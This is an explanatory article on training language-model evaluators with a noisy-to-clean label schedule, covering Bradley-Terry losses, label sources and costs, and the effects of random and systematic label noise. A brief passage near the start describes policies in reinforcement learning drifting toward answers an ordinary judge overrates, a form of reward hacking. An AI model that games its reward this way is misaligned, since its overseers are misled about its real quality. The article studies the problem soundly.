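# Training language-model evaluators on noisy labels first and clean labels last

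## Evaluator models, their training labels and the noisy-to-clean schedule

An evaluator is a language model that scores, compares or criticises the outputs of other language models. Developers train it on labels, which record how good an answer is or which of two answers is better. Reliable labels are scarce because someone competent has to read the answers. A noisy-to-clean schedule therefore starts training on plentiful but less reliable labels, such as forum votes, crowd scores or ratings by other models, and finishes on a small set verified by experts, repeated annotation or an automatic check.

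Developers use evaluators mainly to rank models, choose among answers and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. To rank models, they have an evaluator judge two models' answers to the same prompts. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the evaluator picks the one to show. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator scores answers from the model being trained (the policy), and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

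This last use is the hardest test of an evaluator. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for evaluators, found that an evaluator's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicts performance in best-of-N sampling but is not enough to predict success in reinforcement learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows one reason. As training went on, policies received ever higher rewards from an ordinary judge, but their scores from a separate gold-standard judge began to fall because the policies had drifted towards answers that the ordinary judge overrated.

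### Three forms of evaluator and their losses

A reward model gives each response a single number. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the usual construction: take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a linear layer that outputs one score. Its training data are preference pairs, each made of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is better. The link between scores and labels is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$,

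$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner.

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the multiples of 3 between 1 and 100. Answer A is two lines long and correctly gives 1683. Answer B fills a page, with headings and a friendly tone, but counts 34 multiples instead of 33 and gives 1785. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability that A wins is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$. A difference of 3 would reduce the loss to about 0.05. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the loss, which depends only on the difference. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give a loss of 1.70, and training would raise B's score and lower A's.

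Regression metrics also output a number, but they learn it from scores of single outputs. They are common in machine translation. *MetricX-24* (2024), a metric from Google, minimises the mean squared error between its prediction and a human rating:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - s_i\big)^2.$$

Human ratings of translations are mainly of two kinds, which *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) compares. Direct assessment (DA) ratings are scores from 0 to 100, mostly from non-experts. For Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) ratings, professional translators mark each error. A minor error generally adds 1 to the score and a major error adds 5, so lower scores are better. A translation with one error of each kind scores 6, and if the metric predicts 4, the squared error is 4.

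A generative judge writes its verdict as text. In the simplest case, it reads the prompt and both answers and outputs one token, "A" or "B", and the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token. If A is the labelled winner and the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. Most recent judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Preference data rarely include reasoning to train on, so developers use reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant method, and points out that the reward gives every token the same credit, regardless of which reasoning steps were sound. *J1* (2025) adds a stricter version, which gives the reward only if the judge is right with the two answers in both orders.

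Whether an evaluator is a reward model or a generative judge affects what it can do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained one of each on the same preference data, starting from the same small Llama model. The judge was clearly better at ranking pairs, but most of that advantage vanished when its verdict probabilities were used as rewards in reinforcement learning. This was partly because those probabilities often collapse toward 0 or 1 once the judge has reasoned to a conclusion, and then carry little information about how much better the winner is.

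### Where a label comes from

All three losses take the label as given. For the two answers about multiples of 3, it could come from at least five places.

Suppose both answers had appeared on a mathematics forum. Readers' votes would then already provide a label, which would only need to be collected. For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues sampled two replies to the same post and labelled the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the winner. This gave them about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. A vote records what readers liked, and some will have liked B's layout without checking its arithmetic. The usefulness of votes also varies between forums. The same team trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, with no later stage on better labels, and tested it on the benchmark RewardBench. Accuracy was 84.4%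 with StackExchange votes, 77.0% with Reddit votes and 69.0% with Quora votes. Quora came out ahead of Reddit on a test built from the choices of real chatbot users, so the quality of a source depends on which judgement the evaluator is meant to learn.

Another language model could rate the pair, and a current one would almost certainly get this sum right. But its mistakes elsewhere tend to repeat. Models prefer their own answers to those of other models, so if B came from the model doing the rating, or from a closely related one, the same bias would recur in every such pair. Crowd workers err less predictably, because one does the sum while another skims and picks the answer that looks thorough.

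In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the rule of thumb that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and model-made data are "low-noise and high-bias". In the vocabulary of label errors, "noise" here means random noise, which is equally likely whatever the example contains, and "bias" means systematic noise, which follows a feature such as length or style. The rule somewhat understates human bias, since Lambert also lists biases that annotators share, including a preference for long answers and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. Asking five crowd workers instead of one reduces random errors but doesn't correct a preference they share, such as one for answers with headings.

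Trained experts are the usual source of clean labels. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's dataset of about 40,000 pairs, whose annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. Three to five people judged each pair independently on a six-step scale. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded the pair if those three were more than two steps apart. Agreement in the finished data is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because of this filter, as the team acknowledges. A clean preference label means only that the winner is better than the alternative, so both may be wrong.

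The last possibility is an automatic check. A few lines of code can compare each final number with 1683, and *JURIST* (2026) similarly labels candidate programs by running them against test cases. Headings don't affect the result of such a check. However, it needs a reference answer or a set of tests, it cannot rank two correct answers, and it exists only for some kinds of task. It can also fail on trivial differences in formatting, such as when a rule that looks for "1683" rejects "1,683".

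Label prices vary as much with the task as with the labeller. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives costs for labelling hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives them for labelling opinions about particular features of a product or service. Lambert gives 2026 prices for preference data.

| Labeller | Task | Cost per example | Source |
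|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Hate speech | $0.083 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| GPT-5.2 | Hate speech | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Three crowd workers | Sentiment | £0.41 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Self-hosted model | Sentiment | at most about $0.0025 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Sentiment | about $0.36 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
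| Human annotator | Preference | about $1 to over $10 | Lambert |
| Frontier model | Preference | under $0.01 | Lambert |

A preference label costs more than a label on a short comment because the annotator must read two long answers. Model labels are usually about a hundred times cheaper, but an expensive model that spends 10,000 tokens on each example costs about as much as a small crowd of annotators. The price per label understates the total cost of expert data. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing roughly $500,000 over six weeks, with much of the early material thrown away.

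Many training sets combine several of these sources, and *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used nearly all of them to train one generative judge. The team began with public collections of written judgements. Older models such as ChatGPT had produced many of these, so the team had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redo the ones from before October 2024, and kept a new judgement only if it agreed with a human label. Public preference datasets have labels but no reasoning, so Qwen wrote several judgements per pair and the team discarded those that disagreed with the label, a procedure called rejection sampling. Qwen also marked models' answers to benchmark questions, including school mathematics, and the team checked its marks against the known solutions. For pairs of chat answers in contrasting styles, the label is Qwen's choice under a stated style requirement, and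 the paper describes no further check. The mixture also includes general instruction data, which contain no judgements.

The training loss combines the ordinary next-word loss on the reasoning with a term at the verdict token that penalises the judge unless the right verdict is more probable than the wrong one by a set margin. Adding the margin term raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average over four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1. Leaving out the rejection-sampled data made its judgements markedly worse, while leaving out the general instructions had little effect. The judge trains on all the data in a single pass, as a filtered mixture that isn't ordered from worse labels to better. The filter also depends on the human labels being right. If a label had wrongly favoured B, rejection sampling would keep only the judgements that defend B's answer, 1785.

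### Ordering the labels by quality

A noisy-to-clean schedule trains an evaluator on one source of labels at a time, from least to most reliable. Let $D_1, \dots, D_K$ be the corresponding datasets in that order, and let $\theta_0$ be the weights of a pretrained language model. Stage $k$ starts from $\theta_{k-1}$, trains on $D_k$, and produces $\theta_k$, so the finished evaluator is $\theta_K$. Usually there are two stages, a noisy one and a clean one. Comparing the finished evaluator with a clean-only baseline, which is the same model trained from $\theta_0$ on $D_K$ alone, shows whether the noisy stage helped.

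*MetricX-24* is trained on the noisier DA ratings first and MQM ratings second. The noisy stage covers more languages, as Juraska and colleagues count nearly 50 language pairs with DA ratings and seven with MQM ratings. They still leave one part of the DA data out of the first stage because its quality is too low. Label quality is rarely the only thing that changes between stages. Here, the rating scale, the annotators' instructions and the range of languages change too, and any of these could account for a gain.

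The noisy-to-clean schedule is older than today's evaluators. *Denoising Neural Machine Translation Training with Trusted Data and Online Data Selection* (2018) trained translation systems on a "progressively-denoised curriculum". A small trusted set helped score the noise in each example of a web-scale collection, and the selection of examples grew stricter as training went on.

The word "curriculum" can be confusing here because it originally meant going from easy examples to hard ones. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) taught a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart by showing it squares, circles and equilateral triangles first. The network did best when it spent the first half of training on these easier shapes, beating networks trained on the full range of shapes from the start or on both sets pooled. A program drew the shapes,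 so every label in both sets was correct and only the difficulty changed.

They formally define a curriculum as a series of reweightings of the target data in which no example's weight ever falls, the variety of the data grows, and the last step uses all the data at full weight. A noisy-to-clean schedule breaks these conditions because the weight of the noisy examples drops to zero and training ends on a small subset. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) gives both the original definition and a looser one that allows any sequence of reweightings. The noisy-to-clean schedule fits only the looser one.

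If noise counts as a form of difficulty, the original principle implies the opposite order, with clean data first. Bengio and colleagues suggested that easy examples may help partly because they are less noisy. They trained a linear classifier on 50 points at a time, and its error was 16.3% when they used only points on the correct side of the ideal boundary, compared with 17.1% without that restriction. The experiment did not test the order of training. Even so, the survey counts noisy data among the harder examples, to be introduced late, and *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) still treats tasks with less noise as the easier part of a curriculum.

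An example's difficulty is separate from the noise in its label. A careless reader can mislabel an easy question, such as the sum of the multiples of 3, and a pair of subtle legal arguments is hard to judge even if its label is perfect. The two overlap, though, because people make more mistakes on hard examples. When Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with large disagreement from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they gave two possible reasons for the disagreement: the task was too subjective, which is a property of the example, or the annotators had missed something, which is an error in the label. The filter removes both kinds of pair, so a clean set made this way is likely to be easier as well. Moving from noisy to clean labels can therefore also mean moving from hard examples to easy ones, which is the reverse of what easy-to-hard methods for reward models do.

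The schedule's value depends first on whether the evaluator learns anything from the noisy labels that it would not learn from the clean labels alone. If it does, the order of the stages, how abruptly to switch between them, and how much the model forgets along the way also matter. The evaluator may also retain some errors from the noisy labels after the clean stage.

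## What wrong labels do to an evaluator

If 20% of the labels in a noisy stage are wrong, an evaluator may still learn to rank every pair correctly, or it may learn to rank a whole class of pairs backwards. The outcome depends mainly on whether the errors are random or follow some feature of the answers.

### Random noise

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose that each label flips with probability $r$. The label in the data favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label did not flip, or if the annotator preferred B and it did. The probability of this is

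$$q = p(1-r) + (1-p)r = (1-2r)p + r.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.2$, $q$ is 0.74. Noise moves the probability towards one half, but never past it as long as $r$ is below 0.5, so an evaluator that fits the noisy labels perfectly still ranks A above B, only with less confidence. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which falls from 2.20 to 1.05 when $q$ replaces $p$. The smaller difference doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

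Noise also makes each label less informative. The usual measure is Fisher information, which expresses how precisely one observation pins down an unknown quantity. A clean label carries $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ about $p$, and a noisy one carries $\frac{(1-2r)^2}{q(1-q)}$. The noisy label is therefore worth this fraction of a clean one:

$$(1-2r)^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}.$$

When the two answers are nearly even, $p$ and $q$ are both close to 0.5 and the fraction is about $(1-2r)^2$. At a flip rate of 20% that is 0.36, so it takes roughly 2.8 noisy labels to replace one clean label. It takes more when one answer is clearly better, where a clean label would have left little doubt.

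| Flip rate | Noisy labels per clean label, near-even pair | Noisy labels per clean label, pair with $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| 40% | 25 | 68 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a corrected preference loss that also uses the factor $1-2r$, dividing by it to undo the bias. At $r = 0.5$ the divisor is zero and there is nothing to learn from the labels. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. Even at 20%, six noisy labels can replace one clean label on a clear pair, and a model's label often costs about a hundredth as much as a person's. If all errors were random, they would be a weak reason to avoid cheap labels.

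The formula assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a version with two rates, $q = (1-\varepsilon_0)p + \varepsilon_1(1-p)$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the chance that a preference for A flips and $\varepsilon_1$ the chance that a preference for B does. Suppose annotators lean towards whichever answer they read second, so they mislabel 30% of the pairs in which the first answer is better and 10% of those in which the second is. The average error rate is still about 20%, but an answer that would win 60% of careful comparisons now wins only 46% when it comes first. Showing the answers in random order corrects this by making both rates average 20%, so the same answer wins 56%.

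### Systematic noise

Shuffling doesn't help when the errors depend on the content of the answers. Suppose that in a fifth of all pairs the worse answer is longer and better laid out, like the page-long wrong sum of the multiples of 3. Labels on these pairs flip with probability 0.6, and labels on all other pairs with probability 0.1. The average flip rate is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, the same as before, and someone who audited a random sample of labels would again find about 80% of them right.

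If the true preference is 0.9 throughout, the evaluator learns 0.82 on the ordinary pairs, which is closer to the truth than the 0.74 it would learn under random noise. On the other fifth, it learns $(1-1.2)\times 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.42$ and so ranks the worse answer higher. More labels of the same kind only narrow the estimate around this wrong value. The share of labels favouring the better answer is 0.42 give or take 0.05 with 100 labels from such pairs, and 0.42 give or take 0.005 with 10,000.

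This kind of reversal can happen only if more than half the labels are flipped on some group of pairs and the evaluator can detect that group. Length and headings are easy to detect, but if the evaluator could not distinguish the well-laid-out wrong answers from the rest, it would learn the average, 0.74, for all pairs.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give a general formula for what noisy labels add to the training loss. They state it for single responses marked good or bad, but the algebra also holds for pairs. If $\rho(x)$ is the chance that the label of example $x$ is wrong, then on average

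$$\text{noisy loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{clean}}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(x)\,(\ell_{\text{noisy}} - \ell_{\text{clean}})\big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss under the right label and $\ell_{\text{noisy}}$ the loss under the wrong one. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference in the second term is simply $d$, the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse. When the correct sum scored 2.0 and the wrong one 0.5, the losses under the right and reversed labels were 0.20 and 1.70, which differ by 1.5.

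Label noise adds $\rho(x)$ to the loss for every point by which a good answer's score exceeds a bad one's. The loss is lowest when the score difference $d$ satisfies $\sigma(d) = 1 - \rho(x)$. This difference is 1.39 at an error rate of 0.2, zero at 0.5, and −0.41 at 0.6, where the evaluator scores the worse answer higher. Pan and colleagues add that noisy labels alone generally do not reveal which examples have high error rates, and their correction method uses a few clean labels to estimate those rates.

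### How much noise evaluator data contain

Labels for evaluators can be wrong more often than the guide's upper figure of 20%. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark for evaluators that detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the supplied documents contradict or do not support. The documents run to as many as 94,000 characters, so checking them is laborious. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, two who agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time, which suggests that annotators mislabel some of the same sentences. A commercial language model, used to label whole answers, was right on 74.9% of them.

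Preferences have no answer key, so researchers usually report how often people agree. The creators of HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 other crowd workers judge pairs from the dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

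Estimating a flip rate from agreement requires assumptions. If researchers and workers erred independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, whereas Wu puts the noise in the dataset at 10–15%. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in preference rather than error. On a pair where 60% of careful people prefer A, two of them chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time.

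Annotators are also poor at spotting a wrong label afterwards. In 200 of the trials, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They noticed the switch in 9% of these trials. In another 21%, they gave reasons drawn from the rejected answer.

Preference data labeled by models have similar problems. *PLC-DPO* (2026) found that the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of model ratings, disagreed with an independent reward model's scores on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out pairs, though either could be wrong on a given pair. Wu also recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback for months until someone inspected the data by hand, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Yet *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats UltraFeedback as nearly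 free of noise and uses its labels as ground truth. Many experiments add noise to datasets like these, so their "clean" condition already contains an unknown number of errors.

### General patterns first, wrong labels later

The harm from random errors also depends on how long training lasts. Early on, a network mostly learns patterns that many examples share. Correct labels follow these patterns and reinforce one another, while random errors pull the weights in scattered directions. After more passes through the data, the network starts to fit individual exceptions and memorises the wrong labels.

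*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a 4-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning with half of its answer labels wrong. Early in training, the model's true accuracy rose equally fast on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. Later it kept rising on the correctly labelled problems but lagged on the mislabelled ones. The paper's explanation is that all problems share the same weights, so an update from a correctly labelled problem also makes the right answer more likely on a mislabelled one. This model was learning to solve problems rather than judge answers, but *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same tendency to train reward models for robots, treating preference labels with a low training loss as probably clean.

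The simplest precaution is early stopping, in which developers test the model on held-out validation data during training and keep the version that scores best. This can still work if the validation labels are noisy too. With two possible labels, each flipped at random with probability $r$, a model whose true accuracy is $a$ has a measured accuracy of $(1-2r)a + r$. At a 20% flip rate, a model that is 90% accurate scores 74%, and one that is 85% accurate scores 71%. Both scores are too low, but the more accurate model still scores higher.

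Systematic noise breaks this method. Take the earlier case, in which labels flip 60% of the time on a fifth of pairs and 10% of the time elsewhere, and suppose every pair has one correct answer. A model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with 80% of the noisy validation labels, while one that has learned to reverse that fifth agrees with 84%. Early stopping would therefore pick the second model, even though it is wrong on a fifth of the pairs.

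Experiments on text classification fit this account. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, Zhu (2025) trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, to sort news stories into four topics. With 70% of the training labels wrong at random, BERT lost only about 10 points of accuracy when training was stopped early using an equally noisy validation set. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the three other topics, so the right topic was still the most common label for any kind of story, at 30% against 23% for each of the others. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the right one is more common only if fewer than 50% of the labels are wrong.

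Zhu then used Hausa news stories labelled by simple rules. One rule labelled a story "Africa" if it named an African country or capital. About half of the labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35 points lower than with clean labels. The training losses help explain the gap. When errors were random, a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one in about 96% of pairs. For the Hausa labels, this fell to 65%, compared with 50% by chance. A rule about country names is as easy for a network to learn as the topic itself, and Zhu found that models often fit such wrong labels faster than correct ones.

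In the next part of the thesis, Zhu examined how much clean data this kind of noise requires. Zhu trained models on rule-made labels for eight English tasks, using plain fine-tuning and four more complex methods, and chose settings and stopping points with either clean or rule-made validation labels. Every method beat the rules that had produced its training data when the validation labels were clean. With rule-made validation labels, the methods barely matched those rules and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings. About 30 clean examples per class were usually enough for validation, and more added little.

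On most of the tasks, once there were more than 10 of those clean examples per class, a model trained only on them (the clean-only baseline) did better than the elaborate methods that used them only for validation. Zhu also fine-tuned a model on the rule-made labels and then on the clean ones, which is a noisy-to-clean schedule. The elaborate methods barely beat this simple schedule even when they too could continue training on the clean data, and this held with as few as five clean examples per class. None of these eight tasks involved judging a model's answers, so the result is only suggestive for evaluators.

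Chen and colleagues give direct evidence that noisy test labels can inflate an evaluator's score. They scored hallucination detectors by F1, which combines the share of hallucinations a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A judge prompted with a few examples scored 0.692 against the human-verified labels of TRIVIA+ but 0.929 against the model-generated ones, apparently because it made many of the same mistakes as the labelling model. It scored 0.613 against labels with random flips, lower than against the verified labels, as the formula for random noise would predict.

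### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

The algebra for random noise assumes unlimited data. To see what happens with real datasets, researchers swap the winner and loser in a fixed share of training pairs and test the resulting reward model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), an early study of this kind, found that accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, although the models' confidence did change.

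Wu trained two small models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion, on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. DeBERTa's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, which left it at chance. The small losses up to 30% make sense given the size of the dataset. For near-even pairs, 160,800 labels with 30% random errors still hold about as much information as 26,000 clean ones. The models also went through the data only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise individual errors.

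Confidence fell much more than accuracy. Swapping 16% of labels halved the average score difference between winner and loser for DeBERTa, and swapping 33% halved it for Gemma. The formula predicts halving at 25% for near-even pairs and at about 19% for pairs with $p = 0.9$, so DeBERTa's score difference halved sooner than predicted and Gemma's later. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise, but two models of different design are weak evidence for that.

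Accuracy also understates the damage. With 10% of training labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, but its accuracy fell by less than a point because gains on some pairs offset losses on others. Errors in the test labels also shrink the measured differences. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, a true fall of 7.5 points is measured as 4.5. The original training labels contained errors too. If 15% were already wrong, swapping 20% of all the labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 29%.

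Random noise also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between response length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, scores still tended to rise with length. A bias towards long answers can therefore grow even when the errors are unrelated to length, presumably because the model relies more on simple features as the signal weakens.

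Wu tested whether this matters in use by having each corrupted DeBERTa model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then judging the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the noise grew and disappeared at 50% noise. But every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates rose, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

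Which labels are wrong can matter as much as how many are wrong. Wu swapped 30% of labels in three ways and measured the share of test pairs that each DeBERTa model then ranked differently from the original. The share was 20% when the swaps were random, 23% when they were on the clearest pairs, and 40% when they were on the closest ones. People also make the most mistakes on close pairs, so real annotation errors may do more harm than random swaps at the same rate.

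*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength improved the reward model. This only seems to contradict the point above, because the paper treats those labels as wrong to begin with, and by that account flipping them corrected them. Low preference strength can mean that the two answers are close or that the label is wrong, so flipping such labels may either harm or help the reward model.

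Two other studies tested noise that depends on content and got different results. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a label being flipped depend on features such as response length, and found that accuracy dropped sharply as flips became more common. It tested language models that were trained directly on preference pairs and whose output probabilities can serve as scores, so the drop isn't strictly comparable with results for separate reward models.

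In one experiment, Chen and colleagues compared types of noise by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to detect hallucinations with four sets of noisy labels. One set came from the language model that was right 74.9% of the time. The other three had 15% errors: the dissenting labels of particular annotators, dissenting labels drawn from all annotators, or random flips. F1 was 0.663 with clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 with the noisy sets. The results show no significant difference between the types of noise, although the paper's introduction singles out content-dependent noise as the harmful kind. One possible reason is that noise reverses a model's judgement only when dissenting labels form a majority on some recognisable group of answers, which seldom happens when their overall rate is 15%.

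## Preference models trained on forum votes before human comparisons

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the idea of training a reward model on forum votes before training it on human comparisons. They added this noisy stage, called preference model pretraining, between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning on a small target set.

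### From votes to good and bad labels

The team collected about 8.3 million pairs from three sources. On StackExchange, they scored each answer by $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. Two answers to the same question could form a pair if their scores differed. For example, answers with 11 and 8 upvotes (scores of 4 and 3) could be paired, but answers with 9 and 8 (both 3) could not. This gave 5.8 million pairs. Each of the 1.1 million Reddit pairs consists of two comment threads that differ only in the last comment, and the thread whose last comment has more upvotes counts as better. The 1.4 million Wikipedia pairs don't use votes. When an editor reverts suspected vandalism, the restored text counts as better than the vandalised text.

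Before training, the team split each ranked pair in two. If answer A beat answer B, the model saw these comparisons:

$$\text{GOOD: }A \;>\; \text{BAD: }A, \qquad\qquad \text{BAD: }B \;>\; \text{GOOD: }B.$$

Both sides of each comparison contain the same text, with "good" in front of one and "bad" in front of the other, so the model learns whether an answer is good or bad rather than how it ranks against another. The conversion is crude because an answer with 8 upvotes becomes "bad" if its partner has 11 and "good" if its partner has 2.

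After one pass through these data, the team fine-tuned the model on seven target tasks at a tenth of the learning rate. One task was choosing the better of two summaries, another was picking the most sensible continuation of a description, and the other five involved ethical judgements. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned without the forum stage. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the forum stage clearly raised average accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. The target tasks often had little in common with forum posts, so the model must have learned something fairly general from the forum data.

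### Rankings that have to be unlearned

Splitting the pairs discards information, but it improved accuracy. Averaged over the target tasks, models pretrained on the good/bad comparisons were 5 points more accurate than models pretrained on the original ranked pairs after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2 points more accurate after fine-tuning on 5,000. This surprised some of the team. Their explanation is that a model trained on ranked pairs learns a detailed ordering of texts, which fine-tuning has to undo if the target task orders texts differently, and that good/bad labels teach a less detailed ordering, so there is less to undo.

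Researchers tested how pretraining on a flawed ranking affects later fine-tuning, using an artificial task of ranking 676 two-letter symbols. They scrambled the correct order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, pretrained a model on each scrambled order, and fine-tuned it on the correct one. The more scrambled the order, the more fine-tuning examples the model needed, and beyond some point it did worse than a model with no pretraining. A model that had learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as one pretrained on the moderately scrambled order. A detailed ranking therefore prepares a model better only if it is close to the target ranking. The noise in the scrambled orders is systematic, because a misplaced symbol is ranked wrongly against the same symbols every time.

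The choice of loss also mattered. Compared with a model that skipped the forum stage, the model that Askell and colleagues pretrained only on comparisons did better with very few fine-tuning examples but worse with more. Pretraining only on predicting the words of the better texts made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit of the forum stage did not come merely from reading more forum text. Combining the two losses worked better than using either alone. The team suspects that a model trained only on comparisons learns trivial features, such as length and word frequency, and that predicting words forces it to use more of the content.

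Anthropic used the same sequence of stages for the reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced HH-RLHF. *WorldPM* presented the first much larger version three years later.

### Choosing a forum

*WorldPM* uses only StackExchange, which had produced more accurate reward models than Reddit or Quora in the comparison of 800,000 pairs from each. The topic of the posts made little difference. A model trained only on the mathematics board scored 83.3% on RewardBench, about a point below one trained on the whole site. The effect of vote margin depended on the benchmark. Training on pairs one or two votes apart gave 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with 84–86% for wider margins, but gave the best result on RM-Bench. A wide margin may partly reflect how many people read the question.

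The Quora data performed poorly mostly because of its labels. Wang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter reward model score the pairs and removed those on which it disagreed with the vote. Training on the remaining Quora pairs raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4%, slightly above the 84.9% for StackExchange pairs filtered the same way. The filter raised StackExchange's accuracy by only half a point, which the team attributes to the site's stricter moderation.

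They also trained models on the discarded pairs. A model trained on the pairs where the reward model disagreed most strongly with the vote scored 15.8% on RewardBench, which means it usually preferred the response labelled as worse. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue against filtering, because it pushes a new model towards the old one's judgements and because the discarded votes may express genuine preferences. Even if they do, most of those votes act as wrong labels for an evaluator meant to pick correct answers.

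### What improves with more votes

For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They measured the loss on test sets from outside the forum during training, and the results depended on the kind of test.

Adversarial tests pair a sound answer with one that reads well but is off-topic, is incomplete or contains a planted error. The loss on these tests fell steadily at all three model sizes, following a power law. Objective tests have a known right answer, in areas such as code, mathematics and science. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. This fits the earlier finding that models below about a billion parameters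 gained nothing from forum pretraining, although the two experiments used different models and tests.

Subjective tests use the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. On these tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

The difference probably arises because votes partly track what objective and adversarial tests measure. A wrong answer on StackExchange usually gets fewer votes than a right one, and the exceptions partly cancel out over millions of pairs. Subjective labels also reflect the judges' own tastes, and a model can match those tastes less well while improving at everything else.

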